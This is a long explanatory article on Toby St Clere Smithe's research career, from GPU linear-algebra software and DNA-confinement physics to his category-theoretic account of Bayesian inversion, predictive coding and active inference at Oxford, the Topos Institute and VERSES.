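# Toby St Clere Smithe: his career and research at Oxford, the Topos Institute and VERSES AI

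## Who is Toby St Clere Smithe, and what did he do before category theory?

Toby St Clere Smithe is a researcher who uses category theory, the mathematics of things that join end to end, to describe how brains and other agents form beliefs and act on them. He began in scientific computing and computational neuroscience, then wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Oxford. He went on to do research funded through the Topos Institute, which studies applications of category theory outside pure mathematics, and then joined the research group of VERSES AI, a company that announced in June 2026 that it would end its AI research.

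His public record starts in the summer of 2013 with numerical software he wrote for a group at TU Wien (the Vienna University of Technology) and released in February 2014. A 2015 physics paper lists him at the University of Gothenburg. By 2018 he was in Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology, and that spring the software company Codeplay listed him among its engineers. His thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, is dated Trinity 2023, Oxford's summer term. Sakthivadivel's undated web page *verses lab* names him as a member of the VERSES research group, alongside the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

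### The ideas behind the later work

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Two arrows join into one when the first ends where the second begins. In a longer chain, it doesn't matter which pair is joined first. Every object also has an arrow to itself that does nothing. For example, railway stations can be the objects and journeys between them the arrows. A journey from Glasgow to York joins with one from York to London to make a journey from Glasgow to London, and staying put is the arrow that does nothing.

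A *functor* is a translation between two categories that preserves joining, so translating two arrows and then joining them must give the same result as joining them first and then translating. Time on board is such a translation, since the minutes of the two legs add up to the minutes of the whole trip. The fare usually isn't, because a through ticket rarely costs the same as two singles. Time on board is therefore *compositional*, meaning that one can compute it for the whole from the parts and how they join. In his thesis, St Clere Smithe calls category theory "the mathematics of pattern, composition, connection, and interaction".

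Many of the arrows in his work are *channels*, processes that take an input and give an output at random with known probabilities. Suppose a kitchen alarm rings with probability 0.9 if there is a fire and 0.05 if there is none (burnt toast, say). Channels join too. If a neighbour phones with probability 0.8 when the alarm rings, and never otherwise, then the joined channel leads from a fire to a phone call with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In general one sums over everything that could have happened in the middle:

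$$p(z\mid x)=\sum_y p(z\mid y)\,p(y\mid x).$$

A *generative model* is an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what it observes. For the kitchen it needs one more number, the *prior*, which is the probability of a fire before anyone has heard anything. Take 1 in 100. *Bayesian inversion* then runs the channel backwards with Bayes' rule, from the ringing to the probability of a fire:

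$$p(\text{fire}\mid\text{ring})=\frac{0.9\times 0.01}{0.9\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.15.$$

If someone has left a pan of oil on the hob and the prior is 1 in 10, the same ring gives a probability of 67%. The new prior changes the backward channel but not the forward one. Smithe's later construction, the Bayesian lens, pairs a forward channel with a backward update that depends on the prior in this way.

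The *Bayesian brain* hypothesis is that the brain represents and updates its beliefs approximately by Bayes' rule. Someone reaching for a glass of water in a dim bedroom combines a memory of where the glass stood with a blurred glimpse of it, and relies more on the memory as the room gets darker. VERSES writes of "a growing consensus within the brain sciences" that cognition works like this. It still seems safer to call the idea a hypothesis, since people can behave roughly according to Bayes' rule without their neurons computing any probabilities.

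*Predictive coding* is a theory of brain circuits that could do this. In the typical model, as St Clere Smithe describes it, one group of neurons represents the current prediction of the input, and another represents the prediction error, which is the difference between that prediction and the actual input. Predictions travel from within the brain towards the senses, and prediction errors travel the other way. People stop noticing the hum of a refrigerator while it runs, for example, but notice at once when it stops. Neuroscientists studying vision developed these models to explain why neural activity can fall as signals become less surprising. They also stacked the circuits into hierarchies, because regions of cortex further from the retina use more abstract representations.

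Exact inversion is easy in the kitchen, where there are only two possible causes. With many interacting causes the sum in the denominator becomes too long to compute. The usual way round this is to start from a guess *q* about the causes and improve it by lowering a quantity known as the *free energy*:

$$F(q,y)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x,y)}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid y)\big)-\log p(y).$$

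Here *x* ranges over the causes, *y* is the observation, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the generative model assigns to the two together. The term with *D* is the relative entropy, which measures how far the guess is from the exact inversion and is never negative. So the free energy is never less than −log *p*(*y*), the surprise of the observation, and equals it only when the guess is the exact inversion. One can compute the free energy because the first expression uses only the guess and the model. In the kitchen with the 1-in-100 prior, a guess of 50% after the alarm rings has a free energy of 3.17 (in natural logarithms). Changing the guess to the exact 15% lowers the free energy to 2.84, which is the surprise.

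*Active inference* is Friston's framework, in which perception and action both count as inference that lowers free energy. A person who expects to be warm but feels a draught can close the gap between prediction and sensation by revising the expectation or shutting the window.

### PyViennaCL

Smithe's first documented project was in 2013, when he took part in Google Summer of Code, a programme in which Google pays contributors to write open-source software under a mentor. He worked for the Computational Science and Engineering group at TU Wien on ViennaCL, a C++ library for linear algebra (the arithmetic of vectors and matrices) on graphics processors, which apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Many scientists programmed in Python instead and kept their matrices in a package named NumPy. *Integrating ViennaCL into the Python scientific ecosystem* (Smithe, 2013) aimed to give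 them ViennaCL's routines, up to at least matrix-matrix products, through a new package that would accept the same commands as NumPy where possible.

His mentor, Karl Rupp, walked through the result in a post, *PyViennaCL*, on the day of release. In his example, the user creates a three-by-three matrix and a vector, copies both to the graphics processor, and multiplies them with an ordinary asterisk. The copying is deliberately explicit. The connection between a computer's main memory and its graphics card can be more than ten times slower than the card's own memory, so a program that moves data back and forth without the user's knowledge can lose whatever time it gains. The multiplication is "lazy", meaning that PyViennaCL stores the expression "matrix times vector" and calculates the result only when the user prints it or copies it back.

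That laziness bears on the main technical problem, which Smithe discussed in a talk at SciPy 2014, a conference on scientific computing in Python. ViennaCL's C++ interface needs each mathematical expression to be defined when the program is compiled so that it can generate suitable code for the graphics processor, but Python users create expressions while the program runs. The solution, according to the talk's abstract on PyVideo's *PyViennaCL* page, is for Python to build a tree that represents the expression. A scheduler then reads the tree, works out the data types, and generates and launches the right code. Smithe also planned to let users add their own operations through PyOpenCL and PyCUDA, two existing packages for programming graphics processors.

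St Clere Smithe announced version 1.0.0 of PyViennaCL on 20 February 2014, describing it as "largely NumPy-compatible" and saying some pieces were missing (St Clere Smithe 2014, *PyViennaCL*). Two hours later, a user replied, "Now here's a package I've been waiting for", and asked for the link because the mailing list had dropped the attachment containing it (Buitinck 2014, *PyViennaCL*).

Version 1.0.3 followed in May. According to St Clere Smithe (2014), in *ANN: PyViennaCL 1.0.3*, it fixed several bugs, and an update to the underlying ViennaCL library raised matrix multiplication to 600 billion operations a second on a GeForce GTX 680, a consumer graphics card. One user asked whether PyViennaCL could use arrays that PyOpenCL had already placed on the card without copying them again. St Clere Smithe answered that it could not yet, but that he expected to have this working by July. The download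 on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, is still version 1.0.3, which handles sparse matrices (those made up mostly of zeros) as well as dense ones, and includes solvers for systems of equations and methods for estimating eigenvalues.

### DNA in narrow channels

Smithe was first author of a 2015 physics paper in *Physical Review E*, *Finite-size corrections for confined polymers in the extended de Gennes regime*, which studied DNA in channels so narrow that the molecule has to stretch out along them. His co-authors were V. Iarko, E. Werner and B. Mehlig, also at Gothenburg, and A. Muralidhar and K. D. Dorfman at the University of Minnesota. The paper lists Smithe under Gothenburg's Department of Physics, with no degree or post.

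Theories of how far such a molecule extends usually assume that it is infinitely long. The group wanted to know how large an error this makes for molecules of the length that experimenters use. They worked in a range of channel widths *D* that satisfies

$$\ell_K \ll D \ll \ell_K^2/w,$$

where *w* is the effective thickness of the molecule and ℓ<sub>K</sub> is its Kuhn length, roughly the distance over which it stays straight. Werner and Mehlig had shown earlier that in this range the statistics of the three-dimensional molecule match those of something far simpler, a random walk on a line. Each step stands for one Kuhn length and goes left or right with equal chance. Two parts of a real molecule cannot occupy the same place, so the model discourages return visits: when the walk lands on a site that it has already visited τ times, it survives with probability exp(−ετ), where ε is a small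 penalty.

The group generated 200 million of these walks and compared them with detailed simulations of DNA as a chain of touching beads, in channels of four widths. The walk model predicts that, after a suitable rescaling, the results for every width should fall on one curve. The average extension matched this prediction very closely, and the variance agreed less well, to within about 10%. Fitting the effective thickness weakens the comparison a little, but the group fitted it at a single width and kept the same ratio for the others.

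For λ-DNA, a standard laboratory molecule that they modelled as 16 micrometres long, the corrections were large. The average distance between the two ends, per unit of length, differed from the infinite-length value by as much as 34%. The variance differed by 87% in channels about 400 nanometres wide. Corrections to the span, the length of channel the molecule occupies, were much smaller, and earlier simulations by Muralidhar and others had put the span of λ-DNA within 3% of its infinite-length value. The corrections therefore matter mainly to experimenters who track the molecule's two ends rather than its span.

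### Simulated neurons

By May 2018 Smithe was still working as a programmer, but on brain simulation. He presented neurosycl at the International Workshop on OpenCL in Oxford. It simulates spiking neural networks, whose model neurons communicate by brief pulses, as real neurons do. *Building a brain with SYCL and modern C++* (St Clere Smithe and Potter, 2018) describes the simulator. SYCL is an open standard that lets one C++ program run on many kinds of processor.

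In their abstract in IWOCL's *Conference Program 2018*, Smithe and Potter begin by contrasting mainstream machine learning with the brain. They write that mainstream machine learning spends a great deal of energy learning from curated data for one task, whereas the brain learns without supervision, using local rules that take little energy. Simulators for studying such rules had mostly served specialists. Smithe and Potter wanted one that non-specialists could use and that would run as close to real time as possible.

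They describe two obstacles. Connections between neurons have different delays, so a spike reaches its targets at different times. Spikes also go to scattered targets in no regular order, so a simple program has to jump around in memory, which graphics processors do badly. To address this, they fixed the network's structure once the user had specified it, so that the program could work out in advance which connections it would need together and store them side by side. The user then interacts with the running model only through simulated electrodes and hooks into the simulation loop, much as an experimenter interacts with a real brain. The talk was labelled a "highlighted presentation" based on reviewers' feedback. The abstract mentions speed comparisons but gives no figures.

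The sources differ on his affiliation. IWOCL lists him under Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology and Ralph Potter under Codeplay. Codeplay (2018), in a notice two weeks before the event, listed Smithe among its staff as a software engineer, and SYCL.tech, a site for SYCL developers, also listed the talk under Codeplay. He may well have held both positions at once. None of the three sources gives dates for the Codeplay job.

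Speed figures do exist for Spike, a second simulator he worked on at Oxford. *Spike* (Ahmad, Isbister and colleagues, 2018) exploited the delays that had been an obstacle for neurosycl. If every spike takes at least eight time steps to arrive, nothing a neuron does during those steps can affect another neuron until they are over, so the graphics processor can run all eight in one go. On a test network of 4,000 neurons, Spike ran about four times as fast as Auryn, the fastest simulator for ordinary processors, when Auryn used a single thread. With eight threads, Auryn was nearly as fast as Spike. On a larger and denser network, Spike ran about seven times as fast as single-threaded Auryn with learning switched on and fifteen times as fast without it.

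Nasir Ahmad created Spike and wrote the paper. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Smithe and James Isbister were core members of the development team, and Simon Stringer supervised all three.

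## How did a doctorate on the brain become a thesis in category theory?

Smithe did his doctorate at the Oxford Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence, in the Department of Experimental Psychology, and his college was St Edmund Hall. Simon Stringer, who had supervised the work on Spike, directed the centre. Mark Buckley co-supervised the doctorate.

The doctorate began as a project on the brain's "cognitive map", its internal representation of the structure of the world. An animal presumably relies on something like this when it takes a short cut it has never used before. Smithe did some of the work he had planned, publishing a simulation of how place cells and head-direction cells (neurons that respond to where an animal is and which way it faces) develop, but he left it out of the thesis. In the thesis introduction, he writes that he soon found "no coherent framework"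 for such a project. Some groups described the cognitive map in the language of approximate inference, others in that of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), and they translated between the two only informally. He grants that people were making progress on the map anyway, but complains that it was hard to carry a result from one group to another.

Smithe had heard that the Quantum Group, in Oxford's computer science department, was working on cognition and linguistics, so he started going to its lectures and "hanging around there". Stringer let him, and in the acknowledgements Smithe thanks Stringer for his patience when Smithe's plans "were not quite as he would have expected".

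### From open games to lenses

In 2018 Smithe went to a workshop on open games. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) had introduced open games as building blocks for economic models. An open game is a piece of a game whose surroundings are still unspecified. For example, when a seller names a price, the price passes forward to the buyer, and revenue that depends on what the buyer does comes back to the seller. A modeller can describe the seller's half alone, leaving the buyer unspecified, and join the two halves later.

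At the workshop, St Clere Smithe realised that predictive coding had the same abstract structure, because it also involves one kind of signal going out and another returning. He says formalising this took him longer than it should have. Meanwhile, he told anyone who would listen about the idea. The first people to take him seriously were Jules Hedges, one of the inventors of open games, and the category theorist Brendan Fong.

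Fong told him about the Adjoint School, a training programme in applied category theory. The 2019 school started in February and finished with a week in Oxford in July, according to its organisers' announcement (Adjoint School (2019)). Students worked in small groups, each with a senior researcher and a teaching assistant. Smithe's group discussed autopoiesis, the way a living thing keeps producing the parts it consists of. The group included Fong, Bruno Gavranović, David Spivak, David Jaz Myers and Sophie Libkind. In the call for applicants, which Milewski (2019) posted on his blog, the organisers hoped "only to make progress" towards a mathematics of such systems. Autopoiesis hardly figures in the thesis, but Smithe writes that he could not have done any of the work without the school and the friends he made there.

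His first paper in the new style, *Radically Compositional Cognitive Concepts* (Smithe, 2019), followed that November, for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It begins with the example of a banana. The concept "banana" occupies a region in a space of colour, texture and taste, and a banana moves through that space as it ripens. Smithe describes the movement with a probabilistic model, then proposes a functor that turns such models into neural circuits, with a layer of neurons for each variable. He argues briefly that the functor preserves joining, because the free energy of a hierarchy is a sum with one term for each level, so each layer only has to exchange signals with its neighbours. He only sketched the proof, and wrote that simulations were in progress. The backward half of each circuit approximately inverts the forward half, but the paper gives no general account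 of how inversions join.

That account came out of a conversation the next month at the University of Leicester, where the SYCO (2019) meeting on compositional structures took place on 16 and 17 December. In *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically*, Smithe (2020) credits Hedges with noticing there that a Bayesian update has the form of a *lens*, a structure from database theory, and with finding problems in an earlier version of the results. Gavranović also took part in the discussion. In March 2020 Smithe gave his first talk on the category theory of active inference to Karl Friston's group, and he released the paper in June.

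### Inverting a chain one link at a time

Suppose a cause *x* produces an intermediate state *y* through a channel *c*, and *y* produces an observation *z* through a channel *d*. Someone who sees *z* and wants to know about *x* could join the two channels and invert the result. Can they instead invert each channel separately and join the inversions? Smithe proved that they can, as long as each inversion uses the right prior:

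$$(d\bullet c)^\dagger_\pi \;=\; c^\dagger_\pi\bullet d^\dagger_{c\bullet\pi}.$$

The dagger means inversion, and the subscript gives the prior. The dot joins channels, and the one on the right runs first. So *c* • π is the prior π pushed forward through *c*, which gives the probabilities of the intermediate states before any observation.

Take an illness that 10% of patients have. A marker in the blood is high in 80% of the ill and 20% of the well, and a test for the marker comes out positive in 90% of high cases and 10% of low ones. A patient tests positive. The first step is to push the prior forward, which gives the probability of a high marker before the test:

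$$0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.26.$$

With this as the prior, inverting the test gives the probability that the marker is high after a positive result:

$$\frac{0.9\times0.26}{0.9\times0.26+0.1\times0.74}=\frac{0.234}{0.308}\approx0.76.$$

Next comes the inversion of the first channel, at the original prior of 10%. A patient with a high marker is ill with probability 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31, and one with a low marker with probability 0.02/0.74 ≈ 0.027. Joining the two inversions means averaging over the marker:

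$$0.76\times0.31+0.24\times0.027\approx0.24.$$

The direct route ignores the marker. An ill patient tests positive with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a well one with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 (it is a coincidence that these figures have appeared before). Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{0.1\times0.74}{0.1\times0.74+0.9\times0.26}=\frac{0.074}{0.308}\approx0.24.$$

If a laboratory assumed that high and low markers were equally common, instead of using the pushed-forward prior, it would put the probability of a high marker at 90% rather than 76%, and the final answer would change to 28%.

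When there are finitely many possibilities, the general proof takes one line. Multiply the two inversions and sum over the intermediate state:

$$\sum_y \frac{c(y\mid x)\,\pi(x)}{(c\bullet\pi)(y)}\cdot\frac{d(z\mid y)\,(c\bullet\pi)(y)}{(d\bullet c\bullet\pi)(z)}=\frac{\pi(x)\sum_y d(z\mid y)\,c(y\mid x)}{(d\bullet c\bullet\pi)(z)}.$$

The pushed-forward probability of *y* appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels, leaving Bayes' rule for the joined channel. This result would not surprise a statistician, but the setting is new. Smithe also proved the rule for continuous quantities, and then abstractly, for any category whose arrows behave enough like channels. He constructed a second category in which each arrow consists of a forward channel and all its possible inversions.

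Those arrows are the Bayesian lenses. In a database, a lens consists of two functions. One views part of a record, such as a customer's phone number, and the other takes the old record and a new number and returns the corrected record. The update needs the old record just as a Bayesian update needs the prior. Lenses belong to a wider family of two-way transformations called optics, hence the word "optically" in the title.

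The backward halves of lenses join in the reverse order. Smithe gives the example of a person at the cinema looking at one part of the screen. The projector determines the whole screen, and the screen determines the light that reaches the eye. The viewer's brain first infers the picture on the part in view, then uses that to update its belief about the whole screen.

Bayesian lenses only partly resemble databases. If a clerk enters a new phone number and then looks it up, the database returns that number, and a second correction replaces the first. Bayesian lenses follow neither rule. In the model above, after one positive test, a fresh blood sample would have only a 38% chance of testing positive. If it did, the probability of illness would rise to 47%, whereas a database would in effect have overwritten the first result and stayed at 24%. St Clere Smithe considers this desirable because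 a belief should combine old information with new.

### The version with Braithwaite and Hedges

The 2020 theorem had a gap at observations of probability zero. Suppose the prior rules out the illness and well patients never have a high marker. If a patient nonetheless has a high marker, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so any answer is allowed and two correct inversions can disagree. Inversion was therefore a functor only up to such disagreements.

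In 2022, Dylan Braithwaite and Hedges, both at the University of Strathclyde, fixed this problem with what they called *dependent* Bayesian lenses, in which the set of observations that the backward channel accepts depends on the prior and excludes whatever the prior rules out. Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe then wrote *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* (2023) for MFCS 2023, a computer science conference. They proved that, with these lenses, each inversion is unique and the translation is an exact functor. The proof assumes that a space can always be cut down to the part that a distribution makes possible. This holds for finite sets and for linear models with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, but they call it "quite a strong assumption in general".

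Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs had already made inversion exact in another way, by attaching a fixed probability distribution to every object. Braithwaite and colleagues object that this makes the distribution a channel produces part of the description from the start, so one can no longer treat updating as a process that takes an observation and returns a new belief.

They call the theorem a "chain rule for Bayesian updating" and compare it with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Backpropagation works backwards through a network's layers to find how each one affected the final error. For two layers *f* and then *g*, it uses the chain rule of calculus,

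$$J_{g\circ f}(x)^{\top}=J_f(x)^{\top}\,J_g(f(x))^{\top},$$

where *J* is the table of a layer's derivatives. The derivatives of *g* have to be taken at *f*(*x*), the value that reached the second layer on the way forward, just as the second channel has to be inverted at the prior that reached it. The resemblance is one of form, and it doesn't make backpropagation a kind of Bayesian inference.

Their worked example is a system that moves at random between a few states, such as weather that is wet or dry each day, with unknown probabilities of changing. The task is to infer those probabilities from a record of past days. The model of a long record consists of many copies of a single day's transition, plus operations that copy or discard a state, so its inversion consists mostly of copies of one small inversion. The model uses one copy of each day's weather for the record and another to generate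 the next day, and the two can never differ. Dependent lenses exclude pairs of unequal copies from the possible observations. Braithwaite and colleagues hoped that programming languages for statistics could use this to reject impossible observations before a program runs, but left the algorithms to future work.

### What the thesis claims about the brain

A brain could hardly compute exact inversions for a world with many interacting causes. But the category of Bayesian lenses also contains pairs whose backward half is only an approximation. In the thesis, St Clere Smithe attaches a score to each such pair to form what he calls a statistical game, and uses these games to construct neural circuits.

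Smithe complained that researchers studying predictive coding would write down a generative model with several levels, work out by hand the equations of a circuit that could carry out inference in it, and then start from scratch for the next model. If translating a whole model gives the same circuit as translating its levels separately and connecting the results, researchers need to translate each level only once, and a computer could do the translation.

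His translation has four stages. It gives each channel a backward half with an adjustable estimate of the cause, and then scores the pair by its free energy, simplified by treating the belief as a bell curve around the estimate. It then moves the estimate in whichever direction lowers the free energy, and finally breaks this movement into small steps. When the cause and the input are single numbers, one step is

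$$x\;\longmapsto\;x+\lambda\left(\mu'(x)\,\frac{y-\mu(x)}{\sigma_c^2}-\frac{x-m}{\sigma_\pi^2}\right).$$

Here *x* is the current estimate, μ(*x*) is the input it predicts, and *y* is the actual input. The prior has mean *m*, the two σ² are the variances of the input and the prior, and λ sets the size of the step. Each fraction is a prediction error that counts for more when its variance is small.

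Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with a variance of 1 reads 25. The predicted reading is the temperature, so μ(*x*) = *x*. At the start the thermometer's error is 5 and the prior's is 0, and with λ = 0.1 the estimate moves to 20.5. It keeps rising, more and more slowly, and settles at 24, where the two errors balance. In this simple case, 24 is also the exact Bayesian answer.

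A second version of the translation also lets the circuit improve its predictions. It changes the strength of each connection in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by the sending neuron's activity. This resembles Hebbian learning, a long-standing idea in neuroscience that the connection between two neurons changes according to their joint activity.

He points out some limitations in the mathematics. He has to assume that the errors in different parts of an estimate are uncorrelated. The translation preserves joining but not the identity arrow, which does nothing, so it is not quite a functor. It also relies throughout on copy-composition, a way of joining channels that keeps the intermediate variable, whereas other parts of the thesis mix this with ordinary joining.

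Anatomists have long known that regions of the cortex tend to be connected in both directions. The abstract on Oxford's record describes St Clere Smithe as "giving a formal mathematical underpinning" to this observation. In the introduction he makes the stronger claim that the compositional structure of predictive coding "explains" the two-way circuitry.

That explanation assumes that the cortex inverts a chain of causes link by link. Such a system needs connections in both directions, because each link needs a prior from one side and an inference from the other. But two-way wiring is weak evidence that the cortex works this way, since feedback connections could just as well serve attention or carry a training signal. Better evidence would have to come from recordings that distinguish neurons carrying predictions from neurons carrying errors, and show both changing as the equations require.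 The thesis reports no experiments on brains, so its theorems would stand even if the Bayesian brain hypothesis turned out to be false.

St Clere Smithe acknowledges many of the thesis's gaps. An earlier chapter describes more realistic circuits, in terms of neurons' firing rates, but he never connected them to the predictive coding results, and he writes that a satisfactory account would have to extend down to "detailed biology". His generative models are static, although the world they are meant to represent changes. In the learning version, connections adapt as fast as the neurons' activity, whereas real ones change more slowly. He also did not develop a general theory of active inference; the thesis deals with perception and leaves action to its closing chapter on future work.

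Two versions of the thesis exist. Smithe finished a draft in December 2022, intending to submit it, and a public preprint has that date. Shortly before submitting, he saw a better way to handle statistical games. He also had to revise the chapter on predictive coding as a result, and the new approach required more difficult category theory, but he judged the change "worth the delay". The version Oxford holds, for a DPhil in Experimental Psychology, is dated Trinity 2023. A citation dated 2022 may therefore refer to an account of statistical games that he later replaced.

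## What did he do at the Topos Institute and in the applied category theory community?

The Topos Institute is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that develops category theory for use in science and technology. David Spivak and Brendan Fong, both members of Smithe's Adjoint School group, incorporated it in October 2019, and by spring 2021 it also had an office in Oxford. The institute's *Spring 2021 Report* (2021) lists Smithe among its researchers, as a doctoral candidate "working on mathematical foundations of cognition and consciousness".

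His papers and slides date his Topos affiliation only roughly. He listed only Oxford in August 2020 and in a conference paper he released in January 2021. By 12 May 2021 he was listing both Topos and Oxford. Over the next two years he listed both on some papers and only Topos on others, and in June and August 2023 he listed Topos and VERSES.

In the acknowledgements of his thesis, St Clere Smithe writes that he received "some funding" through Topos from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) for work on the category theory of predictive coding and approximate inference. This was probably part of a grant that FQXi awarded to Sean Tull at Topos for the project "Categorical Theories of Consciousness: Bridging Neuroscience and Fundamental Physics". According to FQXi's *Categorical Theories of Consciousness*, the plan was to express several theories of consciousness in category theory, including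 predictive processing, the wider family of theories to which predictive coding belongs.

FQXi names three co-investigators on that project, including Johannes Kleiner but not Smithe. But Tull, Kleiner and St Clere Smithe (2023), in *Active Inference in String Diagrams*, thank FQXi and the Fetzer Franklin Fund for a grant whose number contains the letters CPW. The letters fit "Consciousness in the Physical World", a funding round the two bodies ran together. The Fetzer Franklin Fund's *Consciousness in the Physical World* call set a deadline of 12 February 2020 for initial applications, and FQXi lists Tull's award beside others from the 2020 round. FQXi's description of the project gives no start or end date.

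### Systems that play games

Smithe presented most of this work at ACT, the yearly applied category theory conference. At the MIT Categories Seminar on 13 August 2020, he gave what he called a slower version of his talk for ACT 2020. In that seminar talk, *Active Inference and Compositional Cybernetics* (St Clere Smithe, 2020), he introduced himself as "(supposedly, presently) a theoretical neuroscientist" and asked how to build a system that plays the games that game theorists study. Bayes' rule defines the right answer to an inference problem, but a brain also needs a physical process to reach that answer.

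In the conference paper *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, St. Clere Smithe (2021) defined a cybernetic system as a game together with a dynamical system that plays it. The game scores how well the system infers or predicts. The dynamical system changes over time and must, roughly, come to rest where the score can't be improved.

His two main examples were the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, and Friston's models of cortical circuits. The autoencoder's dynamics adjust the strengths of its connections. In Friston's models, the beliefs also change. Smithe's definition covered both, but he marked the seminar slides "work in progress!" and noted beside one construction that he had not yet proved it made complete sense. A year later he called this part of the definition "ill-defined" and its treatment of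 action "overly abstract".

### Polynomial interfaces

By then he had a different way to describe action. In *Compositional Active Inference*, St Clere Smithe (2021) proposed that an agent acts by changing its shape, or by joining itself to part of the world and changing the shape of that. He presented the idea at Finding the Right Abstractions, an online meeting in May 2021 where Topos brought its researchers together with computer scientists and AI experts to look for new foundational approaches to AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, funded the meeting.

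He developed the idea in a paper that he submitted to ACT 2021. St. Clere Smithe (2021), in *Polynomial Life*, gives the example of a hedgehog. When it rolls into a ball, it changes what others can see of it, and it also changes what can touch it, because its belly is now out of reach. An adequate description of its boundary therefore has to list the possible configurations and, for each one, the signals that can then arrive. A polynomial does this:

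$$p=\sum_{i} y^{p[i]}.$$

Here *i* ranges over the system's configurations, which are also its outputs, and *p*[*i*] is the set of inputs the system can receive in configuration *i*. The letter *y* is a placeholder, not an unknown to solve for.

St. Clere Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference II*, uses the example of an eye, which can see only when its lid is open. Suppose an open eye can receive any of four images. Its interface *p* is then *y*⁴ + *y*, with one term for the open lid and one for the shut lid. Setting *y* to 1 gives 2, the number of configurations, which is why he writes *p*(1) for the set of them. A shut eye receives no images, but its exponent is 1 rather than 0 because "nothing to see" counts as a single, uninformative input. With an exponent of 0, the system would have no input for its next step, so it could never open the eye again.

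To put two systems side by side, one pairs their configurations and pairs their inputs. For two such eyes this gives

$$(y^4+y)\otimes(y^4+y)=y^{16}+2y^4+y.$$

With both eyes open, there are sixteen possible pairs of images. With one eye open, which can happen in two ways, there are four possible images, and with both shut there is only darkness. Systems can also affect each other. If a person holds a torch, what the eye receives depends on what the hand does. Smithe describes such couplings with maps that, like lenses, have a forward half and a backward half. The forward half computes the configuration of the whole from those of the parts, and the backward half computes the input each part receives.

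In active inference, researchers usually describe a system's boundary as a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that make the inside and outside statistically independent once their values are known. Smithe thought that polynomials could make this idea precise and clear up much of the confusion about it. Polynomials can usefully represent how a system's possible signals change with its shape, but they contain no probabilities, so any claim about statistical independence still has to depend on how the system behaves. He used polynomial interfaces again in 2024 for structured active inference.

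*Polynomial Life* also sketches some biological examples. One is *homeostasis*, the way an organism keeps its internal conditions within limits. For example, a lizard might sense its own temperature and have a prior that puts nearly all the probability between 30 and 38 degrees. At 25 degrees its sensations are very surprising. The prior is too strong to change, so the lizard lowers its free energy by moving into the sun. Smithe describes the formation of an embryo similarly, as many such systems that each seek a preferred concentration of a signalling molecule and so arrange themselves into a pattern. He proved the main mathematical results but only sketched the rest, and called the paper work in progress.

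In the May talk he had gone further, suggesting, speculatively as he put it, that finding one's way through a space is just like finding a mathematical proof. He also asked whether one could use logic to constrain an agent's behaviour, which was the part closest to the meeting's purpose, but left the question open.

### What happens behind the interface

An interface describes what a system could show and receive but not what it does. Smithe's paper for ACT 2022, *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* (St. Clere Smithe, 2022), added the behaviour by giving each system a set of internal states and two rules. The output rule chooses a configuration for each state. The update rule takes a state and an input that is possible in that configuration, and returns the next state.

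An animal with the one-eyed interface above might have two states, awake and asleep. Each state needs a rule that sets the animal's configuration and gives a next state for every possible input. If the eye is open, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign next states to the four images, and if it is shut, there are 2. That makes 18 possible rules for each state, which is *y*⁴ + *y* with *y* set to 2, the number of states. Mathematicians call a choice of one rule for every state a *coalgebra*.

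Coalgebras were already a standard tool for machines that move in steps. Smithe extended them to continuous time by requiring that running a system for *t* seconds and then for *s* seconds gives the same result as running it for *t* + *s* seconds, provided the inputs are the same. He also let the next state be random. The framework then covers differential equations and several kinds of random process, and it allows one system to contain a gap that another can fill.

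He needed this machinery for his thesis, where he translates statistical models into neural circuits. Friston's free energy principle suggests a translation in the opposite direction, from any adaptive system to a process of inference. Smithe hoped the two translations would be closely related mathematically, but in 2022 he left this for future work.

### Statistical games

The translation starts from *statistical games*, which are Bayesian lenses with a loss that scores their approximate inversions. The obvious loss is the relative entropy *D* between the approximate and exact inversions. If the loss of a chain of inferences were the sum of the losses of its steps, one could check and improve each step separately.

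The standard result that suggests this is the *chain rule*. For two distributions *p* and *q* over a pair of variables *y* and *z*,

$$D\big(p(y,z),q(y,z)\big)=D\big(p(y),q(y)\big)+\sum_y p(y)\,D\big(p(z\mid y),q(z\mid y)\big).$$

It holds because relative entropy is an average of logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The probability of a pair is the product *p*(*y*) *p*(*z* | *y*), so its logarithm is a sum of one term for each link.

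Suppose a commuter takes the bus on half of all mornings and walks on the others. She arrives on time with probability 0.9 by bus and 0.5 on foot. A colleague believes that she takes the bus on 75% of mornings and is on time with probability 0.7 either way. In natural logarithms, his error about how she travels is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.75}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.25}\approx0.144.$$

His error about punctuality is 0.116 for the bus and 0.087 for walking, which averages 0.102. Adding his error about transport gives 0.246, the same figure as computing the relative entropy directly from the four combinations of transport and punctuality.

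But joining channels in the ordinary way sums out the middle variable, here the means of transport. The commuter is on time with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same probability the colleague assigns. The relative entropy between the joined channels is therefore 0, although the colleague is wrong about both links. The chain rule fails because the logarithm now applies to a sum, which it does not split into separate terms.

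St Clere Smithe (2023), in *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games*, his paper for ACT 2023, avoids this with *copy-composition*. Before the second channel uses the middle variable, one makes a copy of it and keeps the copy in the output:

$$(d\bullet^2 c)(y,z\mid x)=d(z\mid y)\,c(y\mid x).$$

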